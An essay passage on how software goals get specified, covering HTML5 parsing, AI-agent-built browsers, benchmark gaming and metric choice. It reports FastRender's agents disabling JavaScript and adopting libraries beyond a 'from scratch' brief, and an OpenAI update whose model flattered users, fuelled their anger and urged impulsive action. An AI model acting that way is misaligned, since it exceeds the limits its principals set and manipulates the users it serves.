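HTML, the language of web pages, used to have the same problem. Officially it was an application of SGML, a 1986 framework for defining markup languages. In the *Introduction* to a book on HTML parsing, Simon Pieters notes that browsers never used an SGML parser. Validators, which check pages for errors, did follow SGML, so they could read a page differently from browsers. In its draft of HTML5, the web standards body W3C (2011) wrote that the resulting confusion "has wasted decades of productivity". Bjarnason recalls in *Tag soup is history* that nothing defined how a browser should handle errors, yet browsers could turn almost any string into a page.

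HTML5 dropped SGML and defined how to parse every document, correct or not. Willison (2009) writes that the rules turn any sequence of characters into a standard document tree, the structure of nested elements that a browser builds from a page. The standard also allows a program to stop at an error, but no browser does, according to *The HTML parser*, another chapter of Pieters's book.

Take this fragment, in which `<b>` starts bold text and `<i>` starts italics:

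`<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>`

The tags overlap, which a tree can't represent, because each element has to be either entirely inside another or entirely outside it. An HTML5 parser handles the fragment as follows:

1. The page has no `<html>`, `<head>` or `<body>` tags, so the parser creates those elements itself.
2. It opens a bold element and puts "one" in it. It then opens an italic element inside the bold one and puts "two" there.
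3. At `</b>`, the italic element is still open. This is an error. The parser closes both elements, but keeps a note that nobody has ended the italics.
4. When it reaches "three", it consults the note, opens a new italic element outside the bold one, and puts the text in that.
5. At `</i>`, it closes the new element and deletes the note.

The result is the same as for this correct fragment:

`<b>one <i>two</i></b><i> three</i>`

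So "one" is bold, "two" is bold and italic, and "three" is italic. A browser could just as reasonably have ended the italics along with the bold and left "three" plain, but every browser needs to make the same choice.

### What it took to get browsers to agree

Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, later said the main challenge was that no two browsers agreed, so the editors first had to work out what existing pages needed (Hickson, 2013). In an early message, Hickson (2006) reported writing a trial parser and running it on several gigabytes of HTML. The parser produced trees slightly closer to Internet Explorer's than Safari's and Mozilla's trees were, while staying compatible with those two browsers' approaches. In the same message, Hickson refused to let each program handle errors in its own way, because the results would then differ.

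Some people suspected that the editors were simply choosing a neat algorithm. Graham (2008) told one of them that the editors had modelled it closely on existing browsers. This made the algorithm much easier to adopt, because a browser vendor that switched to it would break few pages.

Van Kesteren (2010) describes how the standard, a set of tests, the Python library html5lib, a validator and a new parser for Firefox evolved together, with changes to each leading to changes in the others. In October 2010, O'Connor wrote on a standards mailing list that Firefox 4 would include the new parser and that test versions of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, already did, but that Internet Explorer 9 was "not quite there". The vendors had good reason to cooperate, because they had been spending money on reverse-engineering each other's browsers.

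HTML is a "living standard" with no final version. WHATWG, a group that Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded in 2004, edits it continuously. Changes must come with shared tests, a practice that *Standard Principles* describes as critical to a high-quality standard.

### Whether PDF could do the same

Around 2004, HTML fitted Dodds's description of PDF quite well. Browsers disagreed with one another, none matched the official definition, and a great many pages broke the rules. Within about six years, browser vendors were adopting a precise definition of how to parse HTML. So even widespread disagreement among existing programs doesn't show that a precise specification is impossible. Insofar as Dodds's argument rests on the PDF case, its conclusion is too strong.

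However, HTML5 isn't the kind of specification Dodds had in mind. It is a long procedure in English, so a machine can't check it directly, and it clearly lacks mathematical cleanness, one of Dodds's five marks of a useful specification. Precision alone is also easy to achieve. Someone could declare the source code of one PDF reader to be the definition of PDF, and it would give a result for every file, but nobody else would have a reason to follow it.

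HTML5 also avoided the question that the PDF work could not answer, which was whether a given file is correct. It still has rules for authors about which pages are correct, but a browser can display a page without checking it against them. SafeDocs, by contrast, was a security programme that aimed to make PDF readers reject dangerous files. A common repair procedure would improve security by stopping attackers from exploiting differences between readers, but it would not identify a well-formed file that contains a phishing form.

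A common procedure for PDF would also be harder to agree on. A few companies make the browser engines that nearly everyone uses, whereas PDF has dozens of viewers and many libraries inside other products. The PDF Association could organise an agreement but has little power to enforce one. Its chief executive, Duff Johnson, told SE Radio that the association is not "the PDF police" and avoids recommending its members' products.

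Evidence of how PDF is used is also harder to collect than evidence for HTML. Anyone can download web pages in bulk, but Wyatt thinks most PDFs probably arrive by email, and these include invoices and contracts that few people would give to researchers. In *Making more sense of PDF structures in the wild at scale*, Allison (2022) analysed 8 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but this large sample is skewed towards PDFs posted online. The PDF standard also takes longer to change. PDF 2.0 took nine years, and a new rule only helps once people replace their old software.

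These are reasons to expect a PDF version of the HTML5 effort to be slow, expensive and perhaps not worth the money, but not to think it impossible. The decision about abbreviated names did the same thing on a small scale, in one sentence. Another option is to restrict the format, as PDF/A does for archives. Archivists can refuse a file that fails validation and ask for a better one, which most people who open an email attachment can't do.

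Users want a PDF reader to show the right picture on the screen, and even a complete set of repair rules would specify only part of that. The HTML5 parsing algorithm produces only the document tree. It determines that "three" is in italics and outside the bold element, but not which font the browser uses, where the line breaks, or how wide the word is.

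## A web browser that displays pages correctly

A browser has to parse a page, lay it out and run its programs. Nobody has proved that a browser does all this correctly, and in the Galois essay Dodds uses a story about aliens to explain why. The aliens will spare humanity only if it releases a formally verified version of GCC within a year. The G7 gives an enormous sum to Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, warehouses of mathematicians prove theorems day and night, and the aliens go home. Dodds bets that verifying GCC in real life would cost less than one phase of the Marvel films, which cost over $2 billion.

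In a second version of the story, the aliens demand a formally verified web browser, and Leroy asks them for a formal definition of one. The aliens had assumed that humans had a specification for Chrome because humans built it. No such specification exists, and humanity is destroyed. Dodds says a verified GCC would be "merely expensive", but nobody can formally state what a verified browser would have to do.

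Three projects from 2026 show how far people can get without a formal specification of a browser. AI agents wrote two browsers, FastRender and SWB, and contributed heavily to a third, Ladybird. The agents worked from standards written in English, shared tests, a list of websites, or the behaviour of an existing browser.

### Web standards and their tests

Web standards exist because early browsers "had to work in roughly the same way", as a Google standards representative explains in Chromium's *What’s Up With Web Standards*. Separate documents cover HTML, CSS (which sets a page's layout and appearance), JavaScript (the language of the programs inside pages) and the functions browsers offer those programs. The documents are written in English, although many passages, such as the HTML parsing rules, are step-by-step procedures.

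Browser developers also share a collection of conformance tests, which check whether a program does what a published standard requires. *Ladybird's first alpha release* (Willison, 2026) reports that this collection, web-platform-tests (WPT), has about 2.25 million subtests. Many subtests are short scripts. One might put a box with a width of 50% inside a box 200 pixels wide, then check that the browser reports a width of 100 pixels for the inner box.

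Other tests compare pictures. One page might draw a green square with an advanced layout feature, while a reference page draws the same square as simply as possible. The browser passes if the two pictures match. Since the same browser draws both pages, nobody has to specify which font it uses or how wide a word is. A browser that left every page blank would also pass, much as a program that returns an empty list passes a test for sorted output, so the suite includes tests in which the two pictures must differ.

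### FastRender: "building a web browser from scratch"

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, published an account of an experiment with large groups of agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes the goal as "building a web browser from scratch". The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of Rust. Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine (Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

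Lin put the standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript in the same repository as the code, and many of the agents' comments refer to them. The agents could also take screenshots of pages and compare them with a picture of the right result, called a "golden sample". Willison writes that a browser suited the experiment because it is complex but "also well specified". Dodds would presumably disagree with that wording, but the two are talking about different kinds of specification. A language model can work from a standard written in English, which a proof assistant can't do.

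However, the standards do not rank features by importance. In a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes an early instruction, "spec implementation", that was so vague that agents spent time on features few pages use. Lin had also assumed, without writing it down, that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents took speed into account only after explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Some of the code leaked memory or froze. A person would have noticed this, but the agents often did not, so Lin gave the system tools to recover.

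Some of the agents' decisions would have surprised anyone who had only asked for a browser. One agent turned JavaScript off because others were still writing the part that runs it. Another added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap so that it could finish its own task without waiting. Agents also adopted Taffy, a library that computes two of the main CSS layouts. Lin had asked for a browser from scratch but had not specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. Listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected the problem.

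Lin could close these gaps easily after noticing them, but found that a list of specific tasks makes agents concentrate on the list and neglect whatever is missing from it. Adding to a partial specification can therefore make agents do worse on the unstated part of the goal. Lin had more success with prohibitions, such as a ban on partial implementations, than with reminders to finish the work.

### The dispute over whether FastRender worked

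Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code did not compile. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, and none of the previous 100 versions compiled cleanly either. The post proposed that the browser in such a project should, at minimum, compile and display a trivial HTML page.

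Lin replied on the forum Hacker News, under the name wilsonzlin, that the agents occasionally left the code incomplete, and published a newer version that did compile. In a second account of the project, Lin explained why so many versions were broken. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole group, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in one another's way. Lin therefore let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. This kept the agents productive, but somebody had to clean up a copy before release, and nobody had done so for the first published copy.

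Willison built the newer version and described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as Lin's announcement. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Willison was still very impressed, and took the faults as a sign that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine. Cursor claimed little more than this. Its chief executive said the browser "kind of works", and an engineer said they would not yet delete Chrome, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

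People also disagreed about what "from scratch" meant. FastRender used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to split HTML into its basic pieces and to match CSS rules to elements. Critics accused the agents of gluing libraries together. Lin answered that the agents were developing most of the major systems themselves, and suggested that a library should be acceptable if other major browsers use it too. That rule is sensible, but Lin proposed it after the agents had written the browser.

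The most serious criticism came from Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who replied to wilsonzlin in the same forum. A browser repeatedly runs scripts, updates the layout and draws the page, and the standards specify how these steps fit together. Terzian wrote that FastRender's version of this loop did not follow the standards and made no sense, and that the design "could never support anything resembling a real-world web engine". The agents had access to the standards and cited them in comments, so access to a prose standard does not guarantee that the code follows it. Screenshots of static pages would probably not reveal this fault.

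Lin partly agrees. An early version without JavaScript had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin calls "a failure of the initial specification". Lin wants better instructions, but Terzian thinks human experts have to be involved at every level of the design, with agents adding features that follow established patterns.

The critic embedding-shapes then built a browser with one agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. The browser used no outside Rust libraries and relied on the operating system to handle text and images. It displayed Willison's site with everything in the right place except for one missing image. It was only a basic renderer, but its size suggests that most of FastRender's code was not needed to display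 a simple page.

### SWB: a list of pages, with Chromium as the oracle

In October 2026 the software developer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build a web browser. The instructions name pages that have to work and don't mention the standards (Rašić, 2026, *AI is building me a web browser*). Rašić wants to read the BBC and Ars Technica, read and post on Hacker News, and use Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub, and doesn't care about scores on WPT or any other synthetic test.

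Dodds suggested in the Galois essay that a browser's real top-level specification might be its user stories, short descriptions of what people want to do with a program. Dodds added that these are typically very hard to express formally. Rašić's list is a set of user stories, and Claude could work from it without anyone formalising it. The list also provides the priorities that Lin's agents lacked, because an obscure feature matters only if one of the pages uses it.

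Rašić decided at the start that Claude may use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images, but has to write anything specific to browsers itself. It may not copy code from existing browsers, and it has to record every source it learns from.

The list doesn't define what the pages should look like, so Claude uses Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, as the reference. It writes a small test, runs it in Chromium, and makes SWB behave the same way. It also compares whole pages. On the BBC's page, SWB puts all 2,745 elements within 2 pixels of where Chromium puts them. Carlini used GCC as an oracle for the C compiler in much the same way.

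Chromium is a more flexible oracle than a test suite because it provides a reference rendering of every page, including pages no test author has thought of. But Claude learns only what it checks, and the positions of 2,745 elements don't show whether a menu opens when clicked. Copying Chromium also means copying its mistakes, which is reasonable if the aim is to show pages as their authors saw them, because many authors will have checked their work in Chrome.

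After seven weeks, Rašić was using SWB regularly to read websites. It still runs complex JavaScript applications poorly, because browsers offer scripts a huge number of functions, which Claude is adding gradually. SWB also loses all cookies when it closes. Most people would consider this a serious fault in their main browser, since they would have to log in to every site again. Rašić is happy with SWB and uses it to open random links precisely because sites can't store cookies or track visits.

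Rašić made no technical decisions, and whenever Claude asked about one, Rašić told it to do whatever it recommended. Rašić did change how the agents worked. At first they ran in parallel and kept editing the same files, so now one agent works on one feature at a time. The project has used only the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription, though Rašić estimates the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at pay-as-you-go prices.

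This is some evidence against Terzian's view that experts have to be involved at every level, at least for a browser that one person uses for reading. Rašić used a newer model than Lin did, so comparing the two projects does not isolate the effect of the instructions. Rašić does not read Rust and has never looked at the 400,000 lines of browser code or the 500,000 lines of tests, and so cannot say whether the design is sound.

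### Ladybird: past Safari on the tests

Ladybird had human engineers and an established design before agents did much of the work. A non-profit organisation backs the project, which has taken more than four years, according to TechSpot's *Ladybird is the first new browser engine in years* (2026). In the argument over FastRender, Terzian had praised Ladybird's code because anyone who knows the standards can navigate it.

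The developers first used agents for a task with an exact oracle, since they could compare the new code's output with the old code's byte for byte (Ladybird 2026). In February 2026 they directed Claude Code and Codex to translate, from C++ into Rust, the part of the JavaScript engine that reads programs. Willison notes that this produced 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

WPT gave the agents a much broader target. In February 2025 Ladybird passed 1,773,799 subtests, and Ladybird (2025) reported that the low-hanging fruit was exhausted. In November 2025 it gained only 7,497 passes, according to Ladybird (2025). Then, in late October 2026, the developers pointed agents at WPT and asked them to fill in missing functionality. The agents made many small fixes, and in five days the total rose from about 2.12 million to about 2.18 million. On 26 October it overtook Safari Technology Preview, Apple's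 test version of Safari. Ladybird (2026) gives the scores at the end of the month:

| Browser | WPT subtests passed | Passes behind Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2,244,397 | 0 |
| Firefox | 2,189,315 | 55,082 |
| Ladybird | 2,184,722 | 59,675 |
| Safari Technology Preview | 2,172,990 | 71,407 |

A browser's score can also rise because the suite grows. Ladybird gained 111,431 passes in October 2025, but Ladybird (2025) attributes most of them to an update that added 100,751 subtests. New tests can't explain much of Ladybird's gain of 75,650 in October 2026, because the other three browsers' scores rose by only about 10,000 each that month.

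On 23 November 2026 the Ladybird project released an alpha, an early version for people who don't mind bugs. In *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) warned that some websites wouldn't work and that the browser would sometimes crash. Ladybird had a higher WPT score than Safari, but almost nobody would conclude from this that it was the better browser for everyday use.

One reason is that the score gives every subtest the same weight. Willison tried several demanding web applications in the alpha, and all but one worked. The exception, Datasette Lite, failed to start because Ladybird lacked a single function, which the source code already marked as something to fix. A missing function may cause a browser to fail only a few of the 2.25 million subtests, even when it stops an application from working at all.

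A tiny departure from a standard can have the same effect. A discussion page, *This Month in Ladybird* (2026), quotes the project's explanation of why logins to the fitness site Strava failed. A function that reads the battery level produced the wrong type of error, and the login worked once it produced the type the standard requires. Few people listing a browser's most important features would have included reading the battery level.

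The developers had already seen the limits of working from tests. In January 2026, after a year of heavy investment in test suites, they announced in Ladybird's *News* that they were shifting their focus to real websites, including Gmail. Using both approaches makes sense because a failing test identifies the exact requirement the browser doesn't meet, and real websites show which failures matter to people.

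The tests are a weaker guide to security. They mostly check that a browser handles legitimate page content correctly, whereas an attacker can search for any input that makes it do something else. Ladybird's *A truly independent web browser* reports that the developers worked on security with the firm Trail of Bits in September. In the announcement, however, Kling still makes "no promises about security today" and invites people to attack the browser. Willison plans to use the alpha only for anonymous browsing, not to log in to GitHub or Gmail.

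### What a proof about a browser can cover

Proofs about browsers have also got furthest in security. Quark (listed in a page of notes on *WebSpec*, a tool for analysing browser security rules) is an experimental browser with a formally verified kernel. The kernel is a small program that every tab must go through to reach things it could misuse, such as network connections and cookies. Quark's developers proved, for example, that one tab cannot interfere with another. Their proofs do not cover the much larger engine that draws the pages, so Quark could display every page as blank and the proofs would still hold.

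WebSpec applies formal methods to web standards. It checks a model of the web against security rules that should always hold, looking for a sequence of events that breaks one. WebSpec showed that a planned change would break such a rule, and the problem was reported to the group responsible for the HTML standard. This shows that people can state some important properties of a browser precisely enough for a machine to check.

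"Displays pages correctly" is much harder to state. One could adapt the correctness condition for compilers by treating a page as a source program and requiring the browser to always produce one of the results the standards permit. Somebody would first have to translate the standards from English into formal definitions, and then keep revising the definitions because the standards change continuously.

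Even then, the condition would fit a browser less well than a compiler. CompCert's theorem excludes programs that perform undefined operations, but people expect a browser to display faulty pages too. Some pages also depend on Chrome behavior that no standard requires, just as some programs depended on stable sorting. A browser could meet the formal specification and still break those pages.

The browser case doesn't establish Dodds's broader claim that most systems can't be specified. Translating the rest of the standards might be laborious but possible, as it was for HTML parsing, at least for the behaviour they define. But nobody has produced a specification of a whole browser, so the second group of aliens still wouldn't get what they asked for.

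Dodds also predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The browsers of 2026 show that this obstacle applies to proving software correct much more than to building it. Rašić left every technical decision to Claude and only had to name some websites. When Willison found a missing function in Ladybird, he could report it, and the developers could add it to a browser that already worked for most other pages. Someone proving that a browser displays pages correctly can't wait for such reports, because the specification has to cover pages nobody has tried yet.

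## A web browser that is better than its competitors

Ladybird passes more conformance tests than Safari, but few people would call it the better browser. "Better than its competitors" is a declarative goal that no web standard defines, so anyone who wants a machine to check it has to define it. Speed is an obvious place to start, because a computer can measure it without human judgment.

### SunSpider and the test that computed nothing

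In December 2007 the developers of WebKit released SunSpider, a set of short, timed JavaScript programs that any browser could run. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 0.9* explains that the programs came from real code and covered many parts of the language, but did not use the document tree. SunSpider therefore measured how fast a browser ran JavaScript, but not how fast it updated a page.

Safari 3 took 9,206 milliseconds to run the tests. More than five years later, Safari 6 took about 250 on a newer laptop, according to WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 1.0*. Some of this gain presumably came from the hardware, but most of it was real progress in the software.

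Internet Explorer 9 was suspiciously fast on a SunSpider test called math-cordic, finishing in 1 millisecond while rival browsers needed 10 (Softpedia, 2010). Rob Sayre, an engineer at Mozilla, made small changes to the test that should have made little difference, but Internet Explorer became about 20 times slower (SlashGear, *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*). Microsoft explained that its engine removed dead code, which is code whose results a program never uses. According to LiveSide, Sayre replied that the engine ignored slow operations such as multiplication, and that the operations it did analyse happened to be those in math-cordic.

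Whatever Microsoft's motive, the test was faulty. In the WebKit bug report *SunSpider*, Stachowiak (2011) noted that the main function of math-cordic was dead code. An engine that skips such code still satisfies the correctness condition for compilers, because the program's output stays the same, but its score no longer measures how fast it computes.

SunSpider 1.0 checked the results of 23 of its 26 tests, so engines had to do the work. The other three depend on the time zone or on random numbers and have no single right answer. It also removed a pause between tests, during which a fast computer could switch to a power-saving mode and sometimes score worse than a slower or busier one. An engine could also delay garbage collection (reclaiming memory that a program no longer needs) until the pause, which was not timed.

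### Why V8's developers retired Octane

Google released its own benchmark suite, Octane, in 2012. According to Chromium Blog's *Octane* (2012), most existing benchmarks consisted of artificial tests that each stressed one feature, so Octane added five tests made from complete, well-known web applications and libraries. Chromium Blog's *Announcing Octane 2.0* (2013) explains that version 2.0 also measured latency because engines interrupt programs to compile code and collect garbage. One of the suite's 17 tests had Microsoft's TypeScript compiler compile itself.

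These programs were much more realistic than SunSpider's, but in 2017 the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, stopped recommending Octane. V8's *Retiring Octane* credits the suite with large early gains, which made JavaScript a viable alternative to C++ or Java for heavy computation. By 2015, however, most engines had the optimisations needed for a high score, and raising the score further made less and less difference to real pages.

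The team compared what V8 did while running Octane with what it did while loading sites such as Facebook, Twitter and Wikipedia. Loading a real site involves a lot of parsing and other preparation that Octane hardly tested. Octane's code also didn't resemble the code in modern frameworks or cover newer JavaScript features.

Some changes that raised the score also made other programs slower. One was inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This saves the cost of the call, but the copies take up memory and take time to compile. The amount of inlining that worked best for Octane was too much for many real applications. V8's developers give several such cases:

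| Change that helped on Octane | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|
| More aggressive inlining | Longer compilation and higher memory use |
| Rules, tuned to Octane, for predicting which objects a program will keep for a long time | Slower code in modern frameworks such as Ember |
| A faster "instanceof", which checks an object's type, for a few cases found in Octane | Significant slowdowns in applications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser |
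| A shortcut for a faulty comparison in one test, worth about 15% | No benefit, and other comparisons became harder to optimise |

A bug in the test itself made it compare two objects with "<" and ">=". Engineers could raise their score by making that comparison run faster.

An improvement for users could also lower the score. Many websites send code that never runs, so most of them load faster if the browser doesn't fully parse a function until the page calls it. Engineers on other browsers noticed that Octane scores seemed to drop when their browsers did this.

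Octane's score was a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly. It was a good proxy for its first few years, because the optimisations that raised the score also helped real applications. Once engineers had made most of those optimisations, the remaining ones were increasingly specific to Octane's 17 tests. So a team that starts with a slow engine can still improve it a lot by using a benchmark that is no longer useful to its competitors.

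### How Speedometer 3 and JetStream 3 responded

The later suites are meant to be closer to what people do in a browser. Speedometer, which WebKit's developers first released in 2014, simulates a person adding, completing and deleting items in a to-do list. For version 3.0, released in March 2024, the developers of all three major browser engines designed the tests together. WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0* describes how they chose the to-do lists' software frameworks using data on which ones websites use and programmers download. They also added news sites, charts and text editors, and placed some of the to-do lists inside large, complicated pages.

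Google's engineers checked whether the tests depended too much on any one function. Google's *The Fast and the Curious* reports that version 2.1 spent a disproportionate amount of its time in innerHTML, which inserts HTML into a page. A browser maker could have improved its ranking a lot by speeding up that one function.

Earlier versions of Speedometer could also stop timing before the browser had drawn the result. Version 3.0 avoids this by relying on the HTML standard's rules for when a browser runs scripts and when it updates the page, the same kind of rules that Terzian accused FastRender of ignoring. All the major engines follow these rules, so the test can schedule its last timer to go off after the drawing is done. A precise standard for one part of a browser thus made it possible to measure another part more accurately. The timing still needed another fix a year later, according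 to BrowserBench's *Announcing Speedometer 3.1* (2025).

JetStream 3, released in 2026, covers heavier computation, such as games and cryptography. Google's *JetStream 3* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. The suite's developers preferred tests that represent a complete task, because it is easy to over-optimise for one small loop. They added a test only when Google, Apple and Mozilla all agreed it was valuable, which makes it harder for any one company to pick tests that suit its own browser. They also dropped a test that had encouraged harmful inlining, the same problem Octane had. SunSpider's old tests remain in the suite but now count as a single item.

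JetStream's previous version also had an arithmetic problem. It scored the start-up of programs in WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run code written in languages such as C++, by dividing 5,000 by the time in milliseconds. WebKit's *Introducing the JetStream 3 Benchmark Suite* explains that the clock rounded times under 1 millisecond down to zero, and Safari became so fast that some of its scores were infinite. The developers first capped the score at 5,000. In JetStream 3, they run each program many times and combine the first run, the slowest runs and the average, so a quick start can't make up for poor performance afterwards.

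New engines can still gain a lot from JetStream 3. Willison reports that in October 2026 Ladybird replaced its WebAssembly engine and became seven times faster on the suite's WebAssembly tests. But WebKit's developers expect JetStream 3, like any benchmark, to go out of date. A specification of sorting doesn't, because "a rearrangement of the input in ascending order" still describes what people want however many programs satisfy it.

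Even if a benchmark stayed accurate, it would cover only part of what "fast" means. *Best web browser 2026*, published by Magic Lasso, which sells an ad blocker, ranks Chrome and Safari joint first. Chrome leads on Speedometer by 42.7 to 41.9, and Safari leads on JetStream 2.2 by 436.8 to 419.2. To name a single fastest browser, somebody would have to decide how much each score should count.

### A weighted score

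The same decision comes up with any list of qualities. Suppose that browser A gets 9 out of 10 for speed, 9 for compatibility with websites and 3 for privacy, and browser B gets 6, 8 and 9. These marks are invented. One way to combine them is to multiply each mark by a weight and add the results. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for compatibility and 0.2 for privacy, A is better:

A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8

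B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.2

Swapping the weights for speed and privacy makes B better:

A: 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.0

B: 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1

If compatibility keeps its weight of 0.3, A wins when the weight for speed is above about 0.43, and B wins when it is lower. Both formulas are precise enough for a machine to check, but no fact about browsers determines which weights are right. Under the first set of weights, one extra mark for speed is worth two and a half marks for privacy, and someone who reads the news and someone hiding from a violent ex-partner could reasonably disagree about that.

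The winner also depends on the method of averaging. Speedometer and JetStream combine their tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a very low score pulls the result down further. With weights of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, A wins by 7.5 to 7.35 under ordinary averaging, but B wins by about 7.2 to 6.8 under a weighted geometric mean of the same marks.

The marks also depend on a choice of scale. Speedometer's scores were originally meant to stay below 100, but fast devices eventually scored over 500, so for version 3.0 the developers rescaled them to start at around 20 to 30. A formula that combined Speedometer scores with marks for privacy could have ranked browsers differently before and after that change, even if no browser had changed.

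This approach can still work reasonably well for one person. The tool for network engineers described earlier infers a user's trade-offs from their choices between pairs of designs, and a similar tool could do this for browsers. One could also add minimum requirements, since no amount of speed helps if a browser can't open your bank's website. But most browser makers want a product that is better for many people, who may disagree.

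### Three users without a collective favourite

Add a browser C, with 6 for speed, 10 for compatibility and 5 for privacy. Three users agree on every mark, and each knows exactly how much each quality matters to them:

| User | Weights (speed, compatibility, privacy) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.0 | A, B, C |
| Journalist | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 6.7 | B, C, A |
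| Accountant | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.7 | C, A, B |

The gamer and the accountant prefer A to B. The gamer and the journalist prefer B to C. The journalist and the accountant prefer C to A. So whichever browser the group picks, two of the three members think another one is better. This is called a majority cycle, or the Condorcet paradox.

If "better" means "preferred by most users", these three users have no best browser, even though each of them has clear preferences. A committee could fill the PDF standard's gap over abbreviated names with almost any rule, as long as everyone followed it. But whichever browser a committee chose for these users, two of them would have good reason to object.

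Averaging the three users' scores puts B first with 7.7, ahead of C with 7.5 and A with 7.4. But this assumes that a score means the same to each user. If the accountant spends all day in a browser and we count those scores twice, C wins.

Cycles don't always happen. A browser with 9 for speed, 10 for compatibility and 9 for privacy would match or beat A, B and C on every quality, and all three users would prefer it. We can define "better" without weights as "at least as good in every respect, and better in at least one". This definition is very hard to satisfy, because the new browser can't be even slightly worse at anything, and somebody has to list everything that matters. Even on just the two speed tests above, neither Chrome nor Safari is better than the other by this definition.

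### The Bing experiment

Companies with many users can avoid some of these questions by measuring what people do. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and others the old one, then compares the two groups. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes how Microsoft did this. In one test, a property website tried six designs for a "find a home" box that earned a fee when people clicked through to partner sites. The best design raised revenue by almost 10%. The site's owners didn't have to define a good design, because they wanted revenue and could measure it.

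Such tests are useful because experts often guess wrong. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. But somebody still has to choose the measure, and choosing one for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, proved difficult.

Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, so the bug looked like a large improvement by both measures. Users searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these now looked relatively useful.

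Kohavi and colleagues found the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. If poor results increase the number of queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user then gets frustrated and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment may record the rise but miss the later fall.

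The number of users can't serve as the measure, because the experiment determines how many people are in each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because a lower number could mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure, on the theory that satisfied users come back more often.

This was a sensible choice, and it would have caught a bug that drove people away during the experiment, but it is still a proxy. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, and had no good way to identify them. They also had to assume that a better experience would eventually attract more users, which this kind of experiment can't test. A browser would present the same difficulties. People might spend more time in one because they enjoy it or because its pages load slowly, and many keep using whatever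 came with their phone.

### The GPT-4o update

Asking users directly whether they like a product can produce misleading evidence, just as repeat searches on Bing did. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, each rating responses for some quality. Together, the signals form a weighted score that a machine optimises, and the choice of signals and weights determines how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

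OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

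OpenAI's Model Spec, a document in English that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks before release measured it. As with FastRender, a requirement written in prose had no effect on the result because nobody had turned it into a test.

In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is close to what Bing did. It also wrote that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it planned to let users choose between several personalities. Browser makers can do something similar with settings, which would help the gamer and the journalist, though somebody still has to choose the defaults.

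OpenAI also decided that it would block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. I think the episode supports that decision only if testers are usually right, and one case can't establish that.

### Competitors keep changing

Another problem with all of these definitions is that they depend on the browser's competitors, which can change. A correct sorting program will still be correct next year, but a browser that is better than its competitors today may not be by then, even if its code stays the same.

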